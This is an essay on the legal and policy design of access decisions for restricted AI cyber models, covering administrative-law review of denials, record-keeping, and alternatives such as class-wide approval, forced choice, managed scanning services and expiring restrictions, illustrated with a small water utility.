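Most critics of *Chaney* start from the fact that inaction can hurt people as badly as action. In *Judicial Review of Agency Inaction*, Bressman (2004) focuses more on why agencies fail to act. An interest group that can push officials into a bad decision can also persuade them to do nothing, and courts guard against only the first. She accepts that giving in may be politically rational, and that a president who directs it is in a sense accountable to voters. She still calls it arbitrary, because the agency is serving a narrow interest instead of the public. She would require agencies to give reasons when they decline to enforce a law, and to publish standards and follow them.

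Her argument applies well to the federal list of trusted partners. A company could lobby for its own place on the list, or against a rival's. Nobody has shown that any company did, but without published standards or reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was based on security or favoritism.

Bressman does not want courts to review everything. She thinks the Utah case probably came out right, even though the outcome favored off-road drivers over wilderness, because judges would otherwise end up running broad programs. Requiring agencies to explain in writing every decision not to enforce would also leave staff less time for the cases they do pursue. Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority in *Chaney*, noted that hundreds of agencies make such decisions every day.

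In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Biber (2008) argues that courts should drop the distinction between action and inaction because it is often impossible to draw. An agency that withholds a requested document can be described as deciding to keep it or as failing to release it. The appeals court in Washington has held that judges can't review an agency's waiver of a shipping license requirement but can review a refusal to revoke a license, though both let a company do what others may not.

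He thinks courts are really deferring to agencies about how to spend limited resources, a theory he sets out more fully in *The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law*. He derives three rules of thumb from it. Courts should defer less as an agency gets closer to a final decision, because by then it has already spent the resources. They should defer less on general policies than on individual cases. And if Congress has given a clear command, such as a deadline, the agency's other priorities should not excuse it from complying.

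Biber had helped with legal research for the environmental group in the Utah case, so he was not a neutral observer. But his approach separates different kinds of inaction. An agency with 400 unread applications could fairly plead a lack of staff. Commerce could hardly have used that excuse for leaving a hospital off its list for Mythos 5, since it had already finished choosing. The 30-day review period in the June 2 order would not count as a command from Congress, because the president set it.

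Sunstein and Vermeule (2014), in *The Law of "Not Now"*, are more sympathetic to agencies. They agree that putting off a decision can endanger public health or national security. But they argue that an agency can't do everything at once, so it has to decide which goals matter more. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"*, they favored giving agencies broad but limited freedom to wait in an early version of the paper.

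The same deference also protects access that an agency has already granted. In the 1970s the FDA proposed to withdraw its approvals for some uses of antibiotics in animal feed, which can breed resistant bacteria, but it never held the hearings required to withdraw them. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* that the agency did not have to hold them. By then the approvals had remained the default for almost 40 years after the agency first questioned them. According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, the Supreme Court has never given clear and complete guidance on how courts should review agency inaction.

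### A denial by the company alone

A hospital could go without Mythos because Anthropic turned it down, because Anthropic and the government reached an agreement that left it out, or because the government ordered Anthropic not to give it access. The effect on the hospital's security team would be the same in each case, but the hospital's legal position would differ.

If Anthropic, acting alone, refuses the hospital or never answers it, administrative law doesn't help the hospital. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies only to authorities of the US government, so Anthropic has no duty under it to give reasons, follow its own published criteria or decide within a reasonable time, even if its decisions resemble a regulator's. Constitutional due process also generally restrains governments, not companies.

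The hospital's contract with Anthropic probably covers only the ordinary service, and a response target is only an aim, like the land bureau's plans. A customer that was approved and then cut off has a slightly better case. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" to withdraw access when it sees violations of its policies, but in many US states a company has to use such discretion in good faith. A court might object if Anthropic invented a violation, but it would be unlikely to make the company approve a new applicant.

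Competition law offers little more, because American companies are mostly free to choose their customers, and the exceptions mainly protect rivals that a monopolist shuts out. Those exceptions would probably not help a hospital, which doesn't compete with Anthropic. A security firm that sold its own code scanner might count as a rival, since Anthropic sells one too, but the firm would have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power while OpenAI was selling comparable models. The companies would run a greater risk if they agreed on whom to refuse, because antitrust law is stricter about agreements between competitors.

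Other laws still apply, so Anthropic could not, for example, refuse an applicant because of the owner's race. But no general rule requires it to be careful, prompt or consistent.

### A denial after talks with the government

A customer that wanted to sue over being denied access to OpenAI's restricted June preview of GPT-5.6 would first have to establish who made the decision. The same may be true of Anthropic's Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews together with the government.

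Officials could say they only gave advice and the company made the decision. To sue them under the APA, the customer would normally need a final agency action, and a suggestion made in a meeting may not be one. The company could say, without admitting legal fault, that it was doing what the government wanted.

Courts sometimes hold a government responsible for a private decision, but the test is hard to meet. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing home patients sued New York officials after the homes decided to move them to cheaper care. The Supreme Court ruled against the patients because they had not proved that the state coerced the decision, or encouraged it so strongly that it was really the state's own.

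Accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview conflict over whether officials approved each customer or OpenAI only shared its list with them. If officials approved each customer, an excluded one could argue that the government had made the decision. If OpenAI only shared its list, the customer would probably lose.

Causation is another problem. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the particular removals. A hospital missing from a preview would have to show that OpenAI would have included it if the White House had not intervened. It would need emails between the two to prove this, and its case might be dismissed before it could get them.

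Reddie sees this as part of a wider shift of responsibility from governments to companies, which become gatekeepers for important technology while also trying to profit from it. An informal arrangement gives officials influence without having to defend a formal order, and it gives the company some protection from blame.

### A denial by government order

An order from the Commerce Department looks much easier to challenge. The June 12 directive came from a named official on a known date and threatened penalties, so it was the kind of coercive act that, according to *Chaney*, gives judges something to review.

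However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of the legal grounds for the directive, exempts most of what Commerce does under the Act from the main parts of the APA. The exemption covers public comment on new rules, the duty to explain a denial, and ordinary court review. A company can appeal some decisions to the department official who runs export controls.

Courts can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond the powers Congress gave them. The second claim is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a suit by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. Because ordinary review was unavailable, Esquel had to show that the department had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court thought Esquel was unlikely to succeed.

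The argument that using a hosted model is not an export might meet that standard, since it concerns the limits of Commerce's power. But a judge could find the statute unclear on this point, and then Commerce would probably win. An argument that the reported jailbreak was too minor to justify the directive would almost certainly fail, because it challenges Commerce's judgment.

Constitutional claims have done better at least once. In August a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, which rested on a different law. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 would struggle to make a claim like Anthropic's, because nobody was punishing it for its speech.

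The hospital would also have trouble proving causation. The government could easily point out that the directive applied to foreigners and that Anthropic chose to shut out Americans as well. The hospital could reply that this choice was predictable, an argument courts sometimes accept.

| Who denied access | Does the APA apply? | Most plausible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | No | Breach of contract, if the customer already had access | The contract leaves the choice to the company |
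| The company after talks with officials | Only if an official made the decision | The government coerced the company | Proving who decided |
| The government, through export controls | Mostly not | Officials broke the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers | Courts defer on national security |

So neither a company's silence nor an official export control gets the review that an ordinary agency's refusal of a license would. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein notes the irony and thinks Congress will have to set the standards and process if the government intends to keep switching models on and off.

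### What each default leaves on file

People can still hold a decision-maker to account without a court, through the press, Congress or an internal investigation, though all of these need a record. Federal agencies explain their new rules at length in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, but as The Regulatory Review points out, they generally don't explain a decision to put something off.

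Developers have not described their internal files in detail. The table shows what each outcome would probably leave behind.

| What happened | Likely record | Who could be asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial by default** | | |
| The developer approved the user | Application, identity check, approval | The reviewer who approved it |
| The developer refused the user | Application, refusal, perhaps reasons | The reviewer who refused it |
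| The application is still waiting | Application and its date | Whoever manages the queue |
| The user never applied | None | Nobody |
| **Access by default** | | |
| The developer cut the user off | Records of use, warning, suspension | Whoever suspended the account |
| The user kept access and misused it | Records of use | Whoever should have noticed |

Under denial by default, wrongful access is easier to trace than most wrongful denials. Access by default reverses this. A defender loses access only if someone revokes it, so there is a date, an account and probably a message to complain about. Wrongful access is harder to blame on anyone because nobody approved the attacker, and an investigator can at most ask why the developer didn't spot the misuse sooner.

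Even without omission bias, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame would therefore prefer that the outcome more likely to go wrong happen by default.

A record is much more useful when it includes reasons. If Anthropic tells a hospital only that it doesn't qualify, an outside investigator can see that the hospital was refused but not whether the refusal was a mistake. If Anthropic says that it couldn't match the registration number, the hospital can check the number, and anyone who looks at a hundred such refusals can see whether the matching works. Even without reasons, the dates in a queue would show whether small applicants wait longer than large ones, but neither company publishes them.

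### An early proposal for published procedures

Before the current programs existed, Kembery and Reed (2024), two fellows at the research program ERA, asked developers to write down their access rules. Their paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that companies' decisions about access were often ad hoc and opaque, with little evidence behind them. OpenAI's safety framework at the time, for instance, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed also worried that a company might favor whichever arrangement brought in the most paying customers, even if it also helped malicious users.

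They proposed that each company publish a "Responsible Access Policy". The company would test what a model can do under each kind of access, such as chat, fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) or a download of the weights. It would also assess the skill, time and resources of each group of users, and present the results in a grid of kinds of access against groups of users. It would commit in advance to conditions for giving a group access or taking it away, and name the people accountable for the decision. For a particular release, it might also publish a short summary of its reasoning, along with a fuller report that included what would change its mind.

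Anthropic and OpenAI have since done some of this, though not necessarily because of the paper. OpenAI's comparison of how many advanced requests its models complete under normal safeguards, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red is close to the testing Kembery and Reed had in mind. Anthropic's three tiers, with different evidence for individuals, small firms and established ones, are a version of Kembery and Reed's user groups. Both companies publish at least some of their criteria.

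The companies have adopted much less of the part about commitments. Anthropic keeps wide discretion to narrow or withdraw access, and it took its list of disqualifying factors off its main help page within two months. OpenAI publishes no criteria for choosing which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber. On their program pages, neither company names a person or committee who answers for access decisions or says what evidence would lead it to open a restricted tier to everyone.

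Kembery and Reed focused mainly on whole groups of users, so even a company that adopted their plan in full would not have to give a particular applicant reasons, a deadline or an appeal. A refused hospital could see from the policy that hospitals were eligible but still might not learn why it had been turned down. The policy would be more useful to outside watchdogs, who could compare it with what the company did, provided that the company had defined terms such as "trusted third party" precisely enough for them to tell when it had broken its own rules.

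## Rules between denial and open access

Kembery and Reed wanted companies to publish rules for whole groups of users. A company could go further and approve a whole group at once, so that its members would not have to apply individually. It could also change who has to act by sending invitations, requiring an answer, providing results instead of the model, or putting an end date on approvals and restrictions.

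### Approving a class of users

US export law already lets whole classes of customers receive some hacking tools without individual approval. A company exporting controlled software normally applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. A license exception lets it skip the application if the sale meets published conditions. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* is the exception for cybersecurity items, which include software for building and controlling tools that break into computers. It favors banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies, so a hospital in China can receive some items under the exception that most other Chinese customers cannot.

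The hospital doesn't have to do anything. The seller has to check that the customer fits the category and can't use the exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the software on a system without the owner's permission. Officials have to act only if they want to change the rule.

Class-wide approval doesn't help defenders who fall just outside the favored class. If the state controls at least 25% of a Chinese water utility's voting shares, the utility counts as a government end user and the exception doesn't cover it, though its supplier can still apply for an ordinary license. A state-run hospital isn't excluded this way because medical institutions never count as government end users.

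An AI developer could similarly give Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest restricted tier, to every hospital on a public register. A hospital would no longer have to show that it deserved access, but it would still have to prove its identity. An attacker who had taken over a hospital's email account might claim the approval before the hospital did.

BIS also approves some foreign customers by name, as "validated end users". It considers a company's record of civilian use, its compliance with export controls and its willingness to let US officials inspect its site. Suppliers can then ship eligible items to the company without a license for each sale. The program covered China and India, and in 2024 BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended it to data centers in specified destinations. A company that BIS turns down can still get ordinary licenses, so it risks little by applying.

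Getting this status is harder than losing it. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the procedures, shows that a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments must vote unanimously to grant it but can remove it by majority vote. If each department had an independent 90% chance of supporting a qualified company, the company would win a unanimous vote 66% of the time and a majority of at least three votes 95% of the time. The committee's rules for the Entity List, a trade blacklist, also favor restriction. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an organization, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

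Export reviewers also use presumptions. Under a presumption of approval, a reviewer approves an application unless there is a good reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to supply a good reason to approve it. Suppose 100 hospitals apply to an access program. Sixty clearly qualify, five clearly don't, and the evidence on the other 35 is inconclusive. The program would admit 95 hospitals under a presumption of approval and 60 under a presumption of denial.

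A presumption of approval most helps honest applicants with little paperwork, such as a new security firm. But a careful impostor's file may look just as inconclusive. Unlike a lapse rule, a presumption has no effect until someone reads the file. It also does nothing for a hospital that never applies.

### Invitations and forced choice

The US government can nominate a company for validated end-user status even if the company never asked. BIS rules require the reviewing committee to notify the company before deciding, and the company may decline.

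An access program could do the same for critical defenders. Anthropic, or a government agency working with it, would list hospitals and utilities, check them against public records and ask each one whether it wanted access. The inviter would have to find the defenders, and those who had never heard of the program would gain the most. Invitations can go to the wrong person, and the inviter may overlook obscure organizations, but there would be a record of each invitation even if nobody answered it.

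A letter alone may achieve little. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's retirement plan. Each received a survey that asked, among other things, when they planned to enroll. In the next four months, 3.3% of the 123 who answered joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. There is no sign that the reminder increased enrollment, though the 3.3% represents only four people.

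Pre-filled forms did much better. In one version, employees received a postcard with a contribution rate and an investment already selected, and could enroll by signing and mailing it. This kind of simplified enrollment raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. An invitation to a hospital could likewise include its registration details and a suggested tier. The hospital would still have to attest to its own security controls, which probably takes longer than signing a postcard.

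A developer or regulator could also require an answer. In their main study, Carroll and colleagues examined a large financial company that had done this by accident. Until November 1997, it gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. It then switched to a telephone system, which employees called if and when they wanted to enroll. It made the change for convenience and did not expect it to affect enrollment.

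After three months, 69% of the employees who had to choose had enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and to five points after three and a half years. The later group took about 30 months to reach the rate the earlier group reached in three months. Employees who had to choose didn't seem to choose their savings rates more carelessly.

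The company made other changes at the same time, including changing the investment options and switching from paper forms to the telephone. Carroll and colleagues think most of the changes made the later plan more attractive, which would make their estimate too low. They could not separate the effect of requiring a choice from the effect of dropping paper forms.

The company also had an unadvertised default that kept anyone who didn't return the form out of the plan. Only about 5% failed to return it, although there was no penalty. The form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and the personnel department chased people who forgot it.

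An access program would need a similar packet. Anthropic could ask an organization's account owner whether it wants access when the account comes up for renewal, but this would miss hospitals with no account. A state regulator or an insurer could reach more hospitals by adding the question to a form they already have to return. The hospital would still have to act, but only once and by a fixed date. The developer would also know that a hospital answering "no" had declined, whereas silence could mean that nobody there had seen the question.

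In Carroll and colleagues' economic model, forced choice works best when people procrastinate and their needs differ widely. Both conditions probably hold for hospitals. But Carroll and colleagues prefer a well-chosen default when people know little about the decision, as with picking investments. A hospital that has never used Mythos is in that position, and a busy manager may tick "no" just to finish the form. The form might work better if it asked only whether the hospital wants help finding flaws, and left the choice of tier to someone who knows the program.

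### Results without the model

A defender can also benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. In August 2026, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run scans in Claude Security. An enterprise customer selects code it owns, and the scan returns a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. The customer can't prompt Mythos to turn one of those flaws into an attack. An administrator has to enable the product, which is a much smaller step than applying for access to the model.

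In a managed service, the customer sees only finished work and needs no approval from Anthropic. Under the October rules, Anthropic required a security firm already in its program to submit a separate application for each service, make six security commitments and name a company officer to sign off on them.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies and consultancies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner keeps access to the model, agrees with the customer on the limits of the work and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

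These arrangements reach organizations that could not pass vetting, because the developer vets the intermediary instead. A hospital with weak passwords is a poor place to keep credentials for a dangerous model, but it can safely receive much help from a firm that keeps them elsewhere. One approval can also serve many customers. If a testing firm had 75 approved users, the limit for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and each completed 20 tests a year, the firm could test 1,500 organizations annually. Testing each of the roughly 50,000 US community water systems once a year would take 34 such firms.

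The results carry some risk, because a detailed list of flaws in widely used software would help an attacker even without a working exploit. The restriction to code the customer owns therefore matters a great deal, but it works only if Anthropic can tell when a customer uploads someone else's code.

Customers also depend on the intermediary, which sets the price, decides which customers to serve first and chooses which systems its product can examine. If Anthropic narrows or withdraws its approval of the firm, every customer may lose the service at once, including those that did nothing wrong. An attacker who breaks into the firm may find reports on hundreds of unrepaired systems.

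The 2025 proposal for differential access includes a version for the most dangerous capabilities, called adversarial testing as a service. Almost nobody would use the model directly. Its owner, possibly a government, would simulate the kind of attacks a hostile state could mount and tell defenders what it found. Human teams can take weeks or months to do this, and few people have the skills.

The owner would have to take the initiative, and defenders would have to let it into their most sensitive systems. If a government ran the service, a company might fear that officials would keep the flaws for spying or use them as evidence in a regulatory case. A private owner might charge more than the neediest defenders could pay. The service would probably also start with large suppliers.

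IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests that the government provide AI-based defensive services directly to organizations with few resources, as CISA already does with its Cyber Hygiene program. A public service would remove price as a barrier, but its users would depend on an agency's budget.

### Who has to renew

An approval that expires requires the user to act to keep access, as OpenAI's security-key deadline did. If a restriction expires instead, whoever wants to keep it has to act.

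| Rule | Who must act to change the outcome | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with no end date | The reviewer, to withdraw it | The user keeps access |
| Approval that expires | The user, to renew it | The user loses access |
| Restriction with no end date | The user, to get approval | The user stays without access |
| Restriction that expires | The reviewer, to renew it | The user gains access |

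The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix have moved from an approval with no end date to one that expires. As validated end users, they could bring American chipmaking equipment into their factories in China without separate licenses. In 2025 the US government decided to end that status for them and for a Nanjing factory owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Fortune, 2025). The Korean companies received annual licenses instead, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) adds that they would have to reapply every year from 2027.

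The companies could import equipment in 2026 under either arrangement. But officials previously had to act to stop the shipments, and now the shipments stop unless the companies apply and officials agree in time.

Expiring approvals close forgotten accounts that attackers could take over, and let reviewers regularly check that users still qualify. They also remove legitimate users who miss a notice. If 1,000 hospitals are approved and 5% of those remaining miss each yearly renewal, 143 will have lost access after three years for reasons unrelated to security. With one renewal every three years, the same 5% rate would remove 50. A developer could avoid many of these losses by renewing active accounts automatically and asking only inactive ones to respond.

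If Lutnick's license requirement for Anthropic's models had expired after 14 days instead of being open-ended, he would have had to renew it on June 26, 2026, or let it end. He might well have renewed it, but someone in the department would have had to decide that the case for it was still good enough.

Reviewers can renew restrictions out of habit. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. Presidents have continued the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than 40 years. They also used yearly renewals of another emergency to keep most US export controls in force from 2001 to 2018, after the underlying statute had lapsed. An expiry date is more useful if the reviewer must publish new evidence to renew a restriction. For a restricted model, the reviewer might have to show that attackers still have no equivalent.

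An expiry rule can also fail in the opposite way, if a reviewer forgets the date and a restriction on a dangerous capability ends by accident. This would matter most for downloadable weights, which nobody can take back once they are released, so an expiry rule suits them poorly.

### When leaving the default is too easy or too hard

Two programs with the same default can have very different results if one makes the default much harder to leave. Ayres shows this with an invented example of 100 contracting pairs who would all like to replace a default term. Replacing it is worth $100 to each of 20 pairs and $5 to each of the other 80, but every replacement does $20 of harm to outsiders. The lawmaker can choose how much it costs to replace the term.

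| Cost of replacing the default | Who replaces it | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | All 100 pairs | $400 |
| $5.01 | The 20 pairs with the most to gain | $1,499.80 |
| $100.01 | Nobody | $0 |

The default is the same in every row. If replacing it costs nothing, everyone replaces it, and the lawmaker might as well have chosen the opposite default. If replacing it costs $100.01, the default is in effect a mandatory rule. The middle cost gives the best result because it deters only the pairs whose gain is smaller than the harm they cause. Ayres calls such a default "sticky".

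The example assumes that leaving the default costs everyone the same. Suppose the 20 pairs with the most to gain are short-staffed, and the same form costs each of them 20 times as much, or $100.20. They then stay with the default, as do the other 80, and the net gain falls from $1,499.80 to zero. A developer that uses one form for everyone could keep small hospitals on the default even when they have the most to gain from leaving it.

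Ayres also discusses altering rules that differ between parties. A hospital on a public register could fill in a shorter form than an unknown company. Other altering rules require people to pass a test. In one of his examples, researchers who want to use personal health records must complete online training and then answer 14 of 15 questions correctly. A test could help a capable new security firm that lacks the records an older one has. It would not keep out a skilled criminal, so it could replace proof of competence but not proof of identity.

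How easily someone can reverse a mistake also matters. Software designers can ask users to confirm that they want to delete a file, or can let them recover it afterwards. Ayres points out that the second method reduces the harm from errors rather than their number. A developer that can detect misuse and suspend an account within minutes can use a shorter application than a developer that needs two weeks to do so. A quick way to correct wrongful refusals would likewise reduce the harm they do to users. But such a remedy helps only if people use it, and Ayres notes that customers rarely use their legal right to cancel a contract during a cooling-off period.

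### A small water utility under four rules

Suppose a town of 3,000 people owns its water utility. The utility has four employees, and its operations manager also looks after the computers. A vendor supplies the control software, so the utility owns almost no code. Operators can log in from home with only a password. The manager has never heard of an access program. The state has 400 utilities much like this one.

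**Class-wide approval.** Anthropic approves every registered water utility for Defense Access. The manager still has to find out about the approval, open an account and prove that the account belongs to the utility, so nothing changes in this town. If 5% of the state's utilities use their approval, 20 get access.

Under **forced choice**, the state adds a question about access to a report that every utility must file. If 95% answer, as at the company Carroll and colleagues studied, half of those say yes, and a third of those who say yes can meet Anthropic's security requirements, 63 utilities get access. This manager says yes but can't provide the required sign-in controls, so the utility still has no access, but the state now knows the utility wants help.

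With a **managed service**, the state pays an approved security firm to test ten utilities a week. The manager has to let the testers in and read their report. The firm can reach 260 utilities in 26 weeks, none of which needs its own approval. In this town, the firm finds the weak login and a flaw in the control software. The utility can fix the login itself but has to wait for the vendor to repair the flaw. If the state cuts the budget or Anthropic withdraws the firm's approval, the utility may never get a second test.

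**An expiring restriction.** Anthropic's block on checking whether a flaw is exploitable ends after 26 weeks unless the company renews it. The utility gains permission without doing anything, but nobody there knows how to use it. The expiry also helps some attackers, though others may already have an equivalent open model.

| Rule | Who must act first | Utilities reached in 26 weeks | What this utility gets |
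|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wide approval | Anthropic | 20 | Approval it never uses |
| Forced choice | The state, then the manager | 63 | No access, but a record of its request |
| Managed service | The state and the security firm | 260 | A tested system and a report |
| Expiring restriction | Nobody | 0 | Permission after week 26 |

These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If the firm could test only two utilities a week, it would reach 52, fewer than under forced choice. The type of service also matters. A Claude Security scan would do little for this utility because the scan examines code the customer owns, and the utility's main weakness is a login.

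The utility can find that weakness without a restricted model. The manager could describe the remote login to an ordinary version of Claude today, and Claude would probably recommend adding a second sign-in step.
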